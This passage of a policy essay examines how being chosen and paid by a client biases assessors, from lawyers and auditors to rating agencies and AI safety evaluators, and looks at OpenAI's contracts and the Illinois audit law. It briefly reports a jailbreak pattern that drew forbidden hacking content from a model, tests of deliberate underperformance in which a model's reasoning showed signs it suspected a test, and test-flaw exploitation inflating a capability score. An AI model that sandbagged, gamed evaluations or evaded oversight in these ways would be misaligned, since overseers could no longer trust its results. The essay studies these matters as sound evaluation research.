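The main difference is that lawyers for the bank and the borrower negotiate the letter. The bank's lawyer says which conclusions the bank wants, and the borrower's lawyer sends back a draft with assumptions and exceptions, which the two then argue about. If the draft assumes that the borrower's board properly approved the loan, the bank's lawyer will strike out the assumption and ask to see the minutes, because board approval is one of the things the bank wants the borrower's lawyer to confirm. If the borrower's lawyer refuses, the bank can demand other protection, change the terms or decline to lend. Enron's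 lawyers dealt with no one who wanted to strike out the assumption about business purpose.

Both sides also rely on what lawyers call customary practice, a shared understanding of what the standard phrases mean and how much checking supports them. When a letter states that a company validly exists, the bank's lawyer knows roughly which public records and company documents the other lawyer has looked at. The practice lets a lawyer accept ordinary facts from a company officer without investigating them, but not facts that the lawyer knows to be false or has good reason to distrust. The lawyer also may not give an opinion that he or she realises will mislead the recipient on the matters it covers. The bank's lawyer, in turn, should not demand an opinion that a competent lawyer in the same position as the opinion giver would decline to give. Keller and Weise's project put much of this in writing,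 but the practice works mainly because lawyers regularly both give and receive opinions.

Lawsuits are rare partly because this process catches mistakes before anyone signs. The letters also mostly cover points on which competent lawyers seldom disagree, and list the doubtful ones as exceptions. But the small number of lawsuits is weaker evidence of good letters than it first appears, because some of the reasons for it have little to do with quality. A bank that sues has to show that the lawyer fell short of customary practice and that the error caused its loss. Most bad loans go bad because the borrower runs out of money, which the letter does not cover, so a mistaken letter can go years without hurting anyone. Firms may also settle claims privately.

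### Who has to be at the table

| Letter | Who wanted it | Who could refuse it | Who stood to lose from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman's true-sale opinion | Lehman, to meet an accounting rule | Lehman's auditor | Investors and lenders, who never saw it |
| Enron's tax opinions | Enron | The tax authority could only challenge the result later | The public purse |
| Penny-stock letters | Shareholders who want to sell, and the transfer agents and brokers who require a letter | Transfer agents, brokers and OTC Markets | Later buyers of the shares |
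| Closing opinions | The bank | The bank | The bank |

The closing opinion is the only one of these letters where the same party asks for the letter, can reject it, and loses money if it is wrong. Transfer agents also ask for penny-stock letters and can reject them, yet those letters still fail. The power to reject a letter does little if whoever holds it has little to lose by accepting a bad one.

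Enron's deals add the further condition that the reader who negotiates the letter must want something different from the client. The other parties to those deals were often large banks with their own expert advisers. But the Joint Committee on Taxation's staff observed that tax law expects unrelated parties to bargain against each other in their own interest, and that this breaks down when both want the same tax result. A bank that wants its money back will protect itself, but it has no particular reason to protect the borrower's shareholders.

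Four kinds of letter are too few to prove a general rule, and three of them are known mainly because something went wrong. Closing opinions also deal with easier questions than tax opinions do, which may partly explain their better record. But the difficulty of the law explains little about the failure of the penny-stock letters, some of which were signed by a divorce lawyer who did not understand the exemption they covered.

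### An AI evaluation with small print

Suppose an assessor spends two weeks testing whether version 3.1 of a model will help with biological weapons. The assessor tests it in English, with the developer's filters on and no access to outside tools. The assessor finds that the model gives no serious help and reports this, listing every limit of the testing on the first page. Two months later the developer is selling version 3.3, which can search the web and run laboratory software, and advertising the model as "independently tested for safety".

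The assessor has done nothing wrong. It had to choose a version and a set of conditions, just as Linklaters had to choose a legal system, and a report without limits would be less honest. The problem arises when the developer uses the old result to cover a different product, much as Lehman moved American bonds to London so that Linklaters' opinion would cover them. A contract term that forbids misleading quotation would help with the sales material, but it would not stop the developer from using the result internally to justify a release. Outsiders would then see the product but not the limits.

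The developer may also supply a doubtful fact. An assessor often has to take the developer's word that customers will receive the tested version, or that the same filters will run on every service that offers the model. If those filters are what block dangerous answers, an assessor that assumes they will be there has left out the most important part of the assessment, as Enron's lawyers did with business purpose. The assessor would do better to follow the practice for closing opinions, which is to check such facts where possible, say plainly when the conclusion depends on them, and never assume something it has reason to think is untrue.

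A large customer can do what the bank does for some risks. A hospital group that wants to use version 3.3 can ask for a test of that version with its own tools connected, object if the assessor proposes to leave out drug doses, and refuse to buy. But the hospital worries about harm to its patients, so it has much less reason to pay for a test of whether a stranger could use the same model to make a pathogen. The people whom that stranger might hurt have no part in the negotiations.

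For harms of that kind, someone else would have to ask the question and be able to hold up the release or sale. An insurer that would have to pay for the damage has a reason to read the limits on the first page, but an official who, like a transfer agent, only needs a document on file has little reason to read them.

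## How much does being chosen and paid by the client change professional judgement?

Studies of court experts, auditors and rating agencies mostly find that professionals lean towards whoever hired them. The lean is usually moderate, varies considerably between individuals, and tends to be larger where the rules leave more to judgement. It can arise because clients pick professionals who already agree with them, or because professionals come to see the matter as the client does after taking the job. Experiments can isolate the second effect by assigning professionals to clients at random, which is not possible with records of real audits and ratings.

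### The same files, scored for opposite sides

American courts ask forensic psychologists and psychiatrists how dangerous an offender is, and the prosecution and the defence often hire their own. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 of these experts to review the same offenders' files and deceived them about which side had hired them. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes the set-up. The researchers offered free training on two standard scoring instruments to experts from 15 states, who agreed in return to score files at $100 each. Three weeks later a retired lawyer told half of them he worked for the prosecution and the other half he worked for the defence, and talked up that side's case for 15 minutes. Only four of the 108 guessed that it was an experiment.

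One instrument was the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, a 40-point scale on which 30 is the usual danger mark. On average, the prosecution's experts scored each of the three main offenders about three points higher than the defence's experts did. The researchers also compared every prosecution expert with every defence expert. In 29% of these pairings the prosecution's score was more than six points higher, which ordinary scoring error should produce less than 3% of the time. The largest gap between the two groups' averages was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of that size means the average prosecution expert scored the offender higher than about 80% of the defence's experts did.

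The gap was much smaller on the other instrument, the Static-99, which leaves less to the scorer's judgement. The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* reports that some experts showed no bias. Experience, specialty and attitude to sex offenders did not predict which experts would be biased. When the researchers sent participants their scores, public employees suspected private practitioners of bias, older experts suspected younger ones, and newcomers suspected experienced ones.

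Both sides paid the same fee whatever the score, so nobody earned more for a convenient answer, though some may have hoped for further work. No group had a neutral client, so the gap is between people hired by opposing sides, and the effect of being hired by one side may be only half as large. The lawyer's talk also makes it impossible to separate loyalty to a client from the effect of hearing only the client's account. An AI developer that briefs its assessor exerts both influences too.

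More recent German research is less clear. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 psychologists and psychology students a deliberately ambiguous summary of a child sexual abuse case, with a letter from the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court. On a scale from 0 to 100, those working for the alleged victim's lawyer rated the allegation's credibility at about 27 on average, and those working for the defence at about 20. The differences between the three groups fell just short of statistical significance, but those working for the defence picked out more of the evidence against the accuser. Half the participants had to enter the evidence in a grid and mark it against three competing explanations. This method is meant to stop analysts from fixing on one explanation, but it made no significant difference.

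Otzipka and Volbert also describe a team that failed to produce the bias using the same letters that had produced it in an earlier study. All this is evidence that the effect is not automatic. But for estimating its size, an experiment on working experts who believed the case was real deserves more weight than an online exercise with a voucher worth a few euros, in which more than half the participants were still students.

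### Estimates that nobody else would see

An assessor who knowingly shades a report to please a client still knows the honest answer. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether people in a similar position still know it too. The study put 112 volunteers into groups of four, with a buyer and a seller of a fictional company and an agent advising each. After advising their clients, the agents wrote down an estimate of the company's value that only the experimenter would see. They earned a bonus if their estimate was close to the value chosen by a panel of accounting and finance professors, which was $14 million.

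The sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents $9.8 million. The agents gained nothing by favouring their client at this stage and could lose the bonus by doing so. They knew their role might have influenced them but badly misjudged how much. The buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their estimates averaged $4.2 million below the professors'.

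This is the main reason to think the bias is partly unconscious. A corrupt agent would have kept an honest figure in mind and given it when honesty was rewarded, but these agents apparently had no such figure. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls the process "moral seduction" and argues that professionals often don't realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

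The 2010 experiment also varied the agents' pay. Some received a flat fee, some shared in their client's gains, and some depended on the client for future business, but the bias in their private estimates did not differ significantly between these groups. The 56 agents were spread over two sides and three pay schemes, with only about nine in each combination, so the experiment may have been too small to detect an effect of pay. It does show that a flat fee does not remove the bias. The Illinois act's rule that an auditor's fee may not depend on the result is sensible, but it would leave this problem in place. In a further experiment, agents who never met their client were somewhat less biased than the others, but the difference could have been chance.

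Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman also tested 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms, using five hypothetical cases in which accounting rules gave no clear answer. Auditors told that the company had hired them approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those told that an outside investor had hired them. These auditors had good reason to be careful, because they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a criminal conviction, and had just signed a consent form headed "Auditor independence and bias". In practice, a client who pays fees and has known the auditor for years might have more influence than the hypothetical one did, but concern about colleagues, inspectors and courts might also restrain the auditor.

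### Experts who already agree

Random assignment removes the client's choice, so these experiments probably understate the effect when clients can choose. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists whose work they would accept in death penalty cases. About two-thirds would work for either side or the court. Another 9% would work for the defence, or for the defence and the court, but not for the prosecution, and they opposed the death penalty more strongly than those who would work for anyone. Nobody would work for the prosecution alone. A fifth would take no such cases, and on the whole they were less favourable to the death penalty than those who would.

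Only 18 respondents ruled out working for the prosecution, and what people write in a survey may differ from what they do. But this mechanism can operate even if no one shops for opinions. If specialists who distrust AI developers refuse to work for them, the pool of available assessors becomes friendlier to developers before any developer contacts one.

Experts also report risk scores differently depending on which side they usually work for. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarises a survey of 109 experts by Chevalier and colleagues. Those who usually worked for the defence preferred ways of presenting a score that conveyed the lowest possible risk. The survey does not show whether they developed this preference through defence work or got defence work because they already had it.

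### What the other auditor would have said

Early American studies of opinion shopping found that when companies changed auditors, the new auditor's first opinion was generally no more favourable than the old auditor's last. Many researchers concluded that shopping was futile. But a company in decline may get a bad opinion from its new auditor and still have had a better chance of a good one than if it had stayed. A company can also shop by keeping a lenient auditor, and those studies left out companies that kept their auditors.

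Lennox (2000) dealt with both problems in *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?*. Lennox first estimated how the auditor's opinion depends on a company's condition, its previous opinion and whether it has just changed auditors. These estimates were then used to predict each company's chance of an unfavourable opinion if it kept its auditor and if it switched, for example 30% and 20%. British companies tended to switch when switching lowered that chance and to stay when staying did, so they were probably choosing with the opinion in mind.

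Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, found opinion shopping in the United States too, and estimated that it motivated 17% of auditor dismissals between 1996 and 1998. These dismissals came later in the reporting period than others, when a company can better guess what its auditor will write. Audit committees, the board members who oversee the audit, were more likely to disapprove of them. Independent members were then more likely to leave the committees that had disapproved.

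Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, auditors must also report on whether a company's internal controls would prevent or catch serious accounting errors. Newton, Persellin and colleagues (2016), in *Internal Control Opinion Shopping and Audit Market Competition*, applied Lennox's method to these opinions, using 11,361 annual observations from 2005 to 2011 of American companies that began the year with one of the four largest audit firms. They found that the companies would have received unfavourable opinions more often if they had made the opposite choice about keeping their auditor. The pattern was strongest where local competition between auditors was strong and when companies dismissed their auditor in the second half of the year. It was weaker when companies moved only among the four largest firms.

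Newton and colleagues do not estimate how many opinions changed because of opinion shopping. Companies dismissed their auditors in only 322 of the 11,361 cases, so switching auditors cannot have changed many opinions. But this count would miss any companies that got a cleaner opinion by threatening dismissal. Newton and colleagues also infer motive from a statistical pattern, and some companies may change auditors for other reasons that happen to go with cleaner opinions. In earlier research they cite, companies with bad opinions on their controls tended to replace their auditor with a better one, which looks more like an attempt to fix the problem than opinion shopping.

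The same data showed no sign of shopping over going-concern opinions, in which an auditor expresses substantial doubt that the company can stay in business. By contrast, research described by the American Accounting Association estimates that 57% of the companies in its sample shopped, and that 16% of the shoppers received a going-concern warning, against 28% of the rest. Compliance Week's *SOX did not end audit opinion shopping, study says*, apparently about the same research, gives the sample as more than 11,000 distressed companies from 2004 to 2012. The difference in samples may explain the conflicting results. Newton's companies were larger and healthier, and fewer than 1% received such a warning, so few had any reason to shop to avoid one. If the estimate uses Lennox's definition, the 57% also includes companies that kept their auditor out of habit when staying happened to make a warning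 less likely.

Local conditions also seem to matter. *Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) found that Spanish companies shopped successfully between audit firms but not between individual partners, whereas research in China had found shopping between partners.

### When bond issuers began to pay

Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its bond ratings until 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had made the same change in 1970. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) treats the gap as a natural experiment and compares S&P's ratings with Moody's ratings of the same bonds. While S&P charged investors and Moody's charged issuers, S&P's ratings were lower. After S&P switched, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's.

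The increase occurred only in bonds that promised higher fees or had weaker credit quality, where an agency has more to gain by rating generously. A general change in S&P's methods would not obviously produce that pattern. This is probably the best evidence that payment itself matters, though it comes from one agency half a century ago. It also does not show whether S&P's old or new ratings were more accurate.

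*Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) compared similar companies and found that those with longer relationships with a rating agency had better ratings but did not default less often. The ratings advantage was larger for companies with more reason to game the process or pressure the agency. Investors had partly noticed, since they demanded a discount on these companies' bonds.

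The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, disagrees, arguing that issuer-paid ratings give a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It notes that even among the mortgage-related securities of the 2008 crisis, those with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years. That is a fair point about ranking, but an agency can rank securities correctly and still rate all of them too generously.

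Assessors can still be biased when someone other than the client pays them. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Some investors must hold more capital against bonds with low ratings, so a generous rating lets them earn the higher yield without holding the extra capital. These investors want a favourable rating for much the same reason that a client buys a sign-off to satisfy a rule.

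### Why the agencies agreed

Before 2008, banks packaged debts into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs) and sold them in slices, the safest of which received the top rating, AAA. S&P and Moody's both rated most of these slices and almost always agreed. In *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (2013), Griffin, Nickerson and Tang asked whether ratings were inflated because banks chose among honest agencies or because agencies bent their standards.

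Griffin and colleagues found that across 2,790 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), slices rated AAA by two agencies did worse than those with only one AAA rating, even though investors had paid extra for the second rating. If banks were shopping among honest agencies, the slices with two ratings should have been safer, because when a slice had only one, the bank may have hidden a bad second rating.

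They then obtained the two agencies' assumptions for 716 CDOs. The agencies' estimates of how likely the underlying debts were to default differed by 30% on average, and their estimates of how much defaults would cluster differed by 57%. These differences should have produced AAA slices that differed in size by about 10% on average, but the published slices were typically identical because the agencies had adjusted them by hand. When Moody's model allowed an AAA slice 10% larger than S&P's did, S&P made its slice about 7% larger than its own model allowed. Moody's enlarged its slice by about 3.5% when S&P's assumptions were more lenient by the same amount.

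Larger adjustments predicted later downgrades, whereas the enlarged slices should have held up well if the agency had good reasons to depart from its model, such as information the model left out. Bankers could also play the agencies off against each other by telling one what the other had indicated, and for a small fee they could break off a contract and keep an unwanted rating secret. A former Moody's manager told the official inquiry into the crisis that they had refused just one CDO, after which the banker went to another agency and still got two AAA ratings.

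Griffin and colleagues did not observe these negotiations, and they accept that shopping and catering overlap, since an agency accommodates a client because the client can leave. Other studies point more towards plain shopping. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *Credit Rating Crisis*, found that slices with a single rating were more likely to be downgraded, the reverse of Griffin's result, though their data stop in January 2008, before many of the downgrades. Owlett (2016), in a student thesis, repeated the comparison on CDOs from after the crisis and also found fewer downgrades among those with two ratings. The thesis is a weak source, but its result fits the possibility that agencies became stricter for a time and banks went back to choosing among them.

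Research on ordinary corporate bonds is similarly split. Griffin and colleagues cite one study which found that competition from a third agency, Fitch, lowered the quality of S&P's and Moody's ratings, but found no sign of shopping. They cite another that found some shopping near the boundary between investment-grade and riskier bonds.

### From accounts and bonds to AI safety

None of these studies tested AI safety assessors. The effect probably runs in the same direction for them, since it appears in professions with little in common beyond a client and room for judgement. Its size is much less certain. The earlier worked example gives a rough idea of how much it could matter, since a pass from one honest assessor there meant a 91% chance that a system was safe.

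Suppose working for the developer raises the pass rate for unsafe systems from 20% to about 28%, the same proportional increase as in approvals among Moore's auditors. If safe systems still pass 90% of the time, a system that passes has an 88% chance of being safe. A shift half as large as the biggest gap among the forensic experts would raise the pass rate for unsafe systems to about 34% and lower the chance of safety to 86%. Letting a developer try two unbiased assessors and publish only a pass brought that chance to 87%. On these figures, an ordinary bias towards the client lowers the chance of safety about as much as a second try does. If the developer can try five assessors who each have the smaller bias, the chance falls to 74%, compared with 78% for five unbiased assessors.

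Bias towards the client is unlikely to affect every part of an AI assessment equally. Counting how many questions a model answers correctly on a fixed test is like scoring the Static-99, and leaves little room for judgement. Deciding whether that score means the model could give dangerous help, or whether a safeguard is good enough, is more like scoring the Psychopathy Checklist or making the adjustments that rating agencies made by hand. The German experiment with the grid gives developers and regulators little reason to expect that a structured template for the argument will keep this judgement unbiased.

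Newton's finding on local competition also gives some support to the theoretical prediction that letting developers choose among more assessors could make attestations less reliable.

Bias in AI safety assessments would be harder to detect afterwards than bias in finance. Mählmann and Griffin could identify generous ratings because bonds default and agencies downgrade them, but many AI failures would be hard to trace to a bad assessment.

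Researchers could measure the bias directly by adapting Murrie's experiment. They could give the same test results to a hundred evaluators, tell a third of them that the developer had commissioned the review, a third that an insurer had and a third that a court had, and compare the conclusions. But an experiment that takes an afternoon would not reproduce years of repeat business with the same client. An experiment in Gujarat, India, came closer because it changed who chose and paid pollution auditors in a working market.

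## Who chooses and pays the outside assessors of AI developers now?

AI developers choose their own outside assessors and usually offer to pay them. Illinois will soon require the largest developers to hire an auditor, and a federal bill would add a more thorough assessment for a handful of them. Both let the developer choose the assessor.

AI developers usually assess their own models. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes a two-stage process in which a company's own teams test what a model can do and then whether the safeguards work. Outsiders can add to either stage "where appropriate", and in practice the company decides when that is.

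Most outside assessors work from public information and publicly available products, according to Brundage and colleagues. A developer that gives an assessor more access can strongly influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes. Even the best current work reaches only the lowest of the paper's four levels of assurance, where the assessor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. Some of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain from a bigger market for audits. But METR and Apollo have tested OpenAI's models before release, so their staff have firsthand experience of this kind of work.

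### What OpenAI's contracts allow

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the terms under which outsiders test its models before release and includes excerpts from the contracts. OpenAI offers every assessor compensation, as direct payment, subsidised use of its models, or both, though some decline it. Payment never depends on the result, so assessors get no bonus for passing a model. They can still hope for another contract, however, and in the experiments described earlier, people paid a flat fee were still biased towards their client.

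OpenAI asks some outside assessors to test a model with their own methods, others to review OpenAI's methods and evidence, and individual specialists to try the model on tasks from their own field and score how useful it is. The kind of work affects how much an assessor can find out. When OpenAI was preparing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it needed to know whether someone could retrain the model to give dangerous help with biology or hacking. OpenAI did the retraining itself and asked outsiders to review the work, because few organisations outside the big laboratories could have repeated it.

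The reviewers' comments changed the final procedure. OpenAI also published which recommendations it had adopted and why it rejected the others. This is better than what most clients do because it shows readers that the assessors wanted something OpenAI did not do, although readers still have only OpenAI's own account.

The contract excerpts restrict publication more than OpenAI's description of them suggests. OpenAI says it reviews assessors' publications to protect confidential information and check the facts. Under one excerpt, an assessor may publish non-commercial research only after OpenAI approves it in writing, and the excerpt does not limit the grounds for refusal. A second excerpt classes the assessor's own work product and the contract's terms as confidential. The excerpts are illustrative and apparently come from more than one contract, so a particular assessor may have better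 or worse terms.

The first excerpt gives unreleased versions of a model extra protection. Their outputs, and any work the assessor produces with them, stay confidential until OpenAI releases that version, and even then the assessor needs approval to publish. But some of the most informative tests use a version that may never be released, such as one that answers every request, however harmful. Testers need such a version to find out what the model knows, because refusals would otherwise hide some of it. Another excerpt ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then customers have probably moved on to another model.

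OpenAI does not use its power of approval to block every unwelcome finding, and its *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) repeats several about GPT-5.5. The UK AI Security Institute found a single attack pattern that got the model to produce forbidden hacking content across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. Apollo tested whether the model would deliberately do badly when it understood that a high score might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment in 52% of these samples and in none of the comparison samples.

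These examples show that unfavourable results can reach the public. Outsiders cannot tell what share of such results do, because they have no list of the findings that OpenAI declined to approve or that an assessor never submitted.

The playbook also shows how much latitude an honest assessor has to produce a reassuring number. When the UK institute let models use 100 million tokens (the units of text that models process) instead of 10 million in simulated cyberattacks, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the higher limit. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle software tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After reviewers excluded successes in which the model had exploited a flaw in the test, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

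A developer that wanted its model to look harmless could therefore hire an assessor with a small budget and a basic set-up, without anyone breaching a standard. OpenAI, by contrast, asks evaluators of capabilities to run at least one baseline through Codex, its own coding agent, and advises them on drawing out the model's best performance. This should make dangerous abilities easier to find, but it also means that the client is advising the assessor on how to run the test. The client can benefit from a high score, because a strong result on a hacking test can be good advertising as well as a warning.

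In September 2026 OpenAI published four areas and seven principles to guide outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle is to allow time to fix problems before findings are published. Security researchers have long accepted similar delays, because publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. The delay is harder to justify for a problem with no quick fix, such as a model's tendency to deceive its developer, because customers keep using the model in the meantime.

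### Assessors that take no money from developers

METR gets most of its income from donations by foundations, individuals, the UK AI Security Institute and others, and a small part from a contract with the European Union's AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones. It does use large amounts of free model access and tokens, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all provided. METR has worked with all five on trial risk assessments. It promises to disclose in its reports any conflicts of interest that it cannot remove.

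Free model time can be worth a lot, as it was in METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face hack. METR cannot spend it on salaries, so it is less tempting than cash, but donations cannot replace access to unreleased models.

METR tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and an early version of Anthropic's Claude before release, and many people took this for an audit. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects that description. The work was a research collaboration, run as an informal pilot under non-disclosure agreements. METR had no right to tell anyone outside the two companies what it found, it lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation, and nobody formally expected its findings to affect the decision to release. Outsiders can easily mistake such work for a sign-off when a developer mentions a respected name and the contract is secret. METR's position has improved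 a good deal since then, and it now publishes reports on both companies.

Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute, so no developer can threaten its budget by declining to renew a contract. Developers still have some influence over its work. In the GPT-5.5 test, for example, OpenAI supplied the malicious requests.

Few organisations can rely on philanthropy, which Tech Policy Press describes as unpredictable and too small to support assessment on the scale that AI needs. Other assessors may accept developers' fees, and OpenAI does not name those that decline. Apollo and Irregular, another outside assessor, have both published assessments of OpenAI models. OpenAI's account of its terms shows that it offered both compensation, but not whether either accepted.

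### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Anthropic has pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September 2026. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

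*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms of Apollo's assessment of OpenAI. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. Apollo will publish two reports, including a list of questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not to remove findings simply because they are unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how any removals affect its conclusions.

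The new terms are clearly better for Apollo's readers than the 2025 excerpts. If OpenAI removes the training records behind a finding that one training method rewarded deception, Apollo can still publish the finding and say that readers cannot check part of the evidence. Under the old excerpt, OpenAI could withhold approval from the whole report, and nobody outside would know that it existed. OpenAI can still argue that a fact is confidential, so how much Apollo can publish depends heavily on how the two sides settle disagreements. The pilot has a procedure for disputes, as well as rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods.

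METR's task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI chose the run, and METR sets its own priorities within it, subject to the access and resources the two sides agreed. This is a reasonable division of labour for a first attempt, but the assessment would not cover a problem in a smaller run.

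Goodfire's work is closer to consulting. It is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the results to improve training, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz also cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an assessor has an unusually strong reason to stay on good terms with a client that might make another offer.

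Mowshowitz thinks that OpenAI picked four good organisations, but that the pilot falls short of what Altman promised because the assessors get selected resources rather than an employee's access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports the same complaint from many AI safety researchers. OpenAI presents the pilot as fulfilling separate commitments under an agreement called the White House Accord.

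The complaint is about access, but the choice of assessors matters too. A developer looking for an easy pass would be unlikely to start with METR and Apollo, so the pilot is some evidence that OpenAI wants real criticism, or at least wants credit for inviting it. But OpenAI also decides whether there will be a second phase and who will take part, so an assessor that writes a harsh report depends on the company it criticised for an invitation to continue.

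### When employees talk to assessors

Embedded assessors learn a lot from talking with staff, and a dispute over such conversations broke out in October 2026. On 9 October, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides.

Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face hack. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he got no further explanation. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information,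 but it gave no further details.

The two accounts are partly compatible, since a company may see a breach of policy in the same conversation that an employee sees as part of the job. Without knowing what Korbak told METR, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI was protecting a legitimate secret or punishing candour. The three researchers said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement over safety. If colleagues now hesitate before answering an assessor's questions, the next assessment will be weaker even if OpenAI's account is correct.

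Apollo's terms for the pilot, which OpenAI announced five weeks later, bar Apollo from publishing what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against a junior employee's mistake or a misunderstanding in casual conversation. It also gives the company a say over whether Apollo can publish the kind of evidence that is hardest to get from documents, such as an engineer's remark that the team rushed a safety test to meet a launch date.

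### What secrecy would hide

A hypothetical developer talks to four assessors about testing an agent that can spend money. Each signs a non-disclosure agreement before seeing the product. Three propose to test whether a stranger's email can trick the agent into making payments, and the developer knows from its own trials that this is possible. The developer hires the fourth, which proposes to test only whether the agent stays within its owner's spending limit.

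If the agreements resemble OpenAI's excerpts, the three rejected assessors cannot describe the product or the discussions. The fourth may not know that the others wanted a harder test, and it cannot publish its contract. The public sees an honest report from a competent assessor. OpenAI's account of its practice names several organisations whose assessments were published, but none that OpenAI approached and did not hire.

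The number of publicly known cases of shopping for an AI safety assessment is therefore weak evidence of how often it happens. If only a few cases are known, they might be all that exist or only those that someone leaked. There are legitimate reasons for the secrecy, since developers have to protect unreleased products and nobody should publish working instructions for an attack. But neither reason requires a developer to hide that an assessor proposed a harder test, or that the developer changed assessors halfway through a project.

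Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement that would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also want assessors to disclose their financial relationships, and a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors. The four organisations in the pilot are already familiar with these ideas, but the contracts that most other assessors sign are still not public.

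### What the Illinois auditor must check

The audit that Illinois will require from 2028 covers only the act's section on safety frameworks. The bill requires an audit of compliance with "this Section", and DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) also reads it in this narrower way. Some summaries suggest a broader audit. Levi and colleagues, for example, describe an audit of compliance with "the Act's obligations".

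The section requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework, report on each new model before or at release, send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, and avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The protection for whistleblowers is in another section, as is the duty to tell the state about a serious incident within 72 hours. So a developer could report an incident late and still receive a clean audit, unless the delay also broke its own framework.

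A bigger gap is that the auditor does not have to say whether the framework is adequate. The framework must explain how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, but the section sets no minimum standard for that decision. Suppose one developer stops a release when a model gives novices modest help with a pathogen, and another stops only when the model could guide them through every step. Both can pass if each follows its own rule. The two audits would not be equal evidence of safety, just as Lehman's legal opinion did not settle how much the bank owed.

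The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". AI assessors have no settled practices yet, so the first auditors will have to decide how many records to sample and how serious a departure from the framework must be before a developer has failed to "substantially" comply. They will have no Illinois precedent to follow, because the duty to follow a framework and the duty to have it audited both begin on 1 January 2028.

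The act's definitions do not cover the "financial interest" that neither the auditor nor the developer may have in the other. An auditor that owned shares in the developer would clearly break the rule, but one that charged an ordinary fee would not, since the next sentence of the act allows it. It is less clear whether the rule excludes a technology company that receives large discounts on the developer's models, or a consultancy that earns far more from the developer through other work than through the audit. The auditor must list conflicts of interest among the people who did the work and explain how it manages them. Most of this information should remain in the published copy after the permitted redactions.

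Officials may not see more than the public does. The text gives the emergency agency and the Attorney General access to the report "with redactions", and DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. The drafters evidently thought officials might sometimes hold an unredacted copy, because another clause exempts any such copies from public-records requests, but the section gives officials no way to demand one.

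The audit clause does not stop a developer from interviewing ten auditors before choosing one, or from changing auditor every year. The duty to publish begins when the developer receives a report. If it dismisses an auditor in October and a replacement finishes the audit by December, the clause does not require either of them to explain what happened. An auditor near the end of its work has some protection, because a developer that dismissed it would risk missing the annual deadline and having to pay a penalty.

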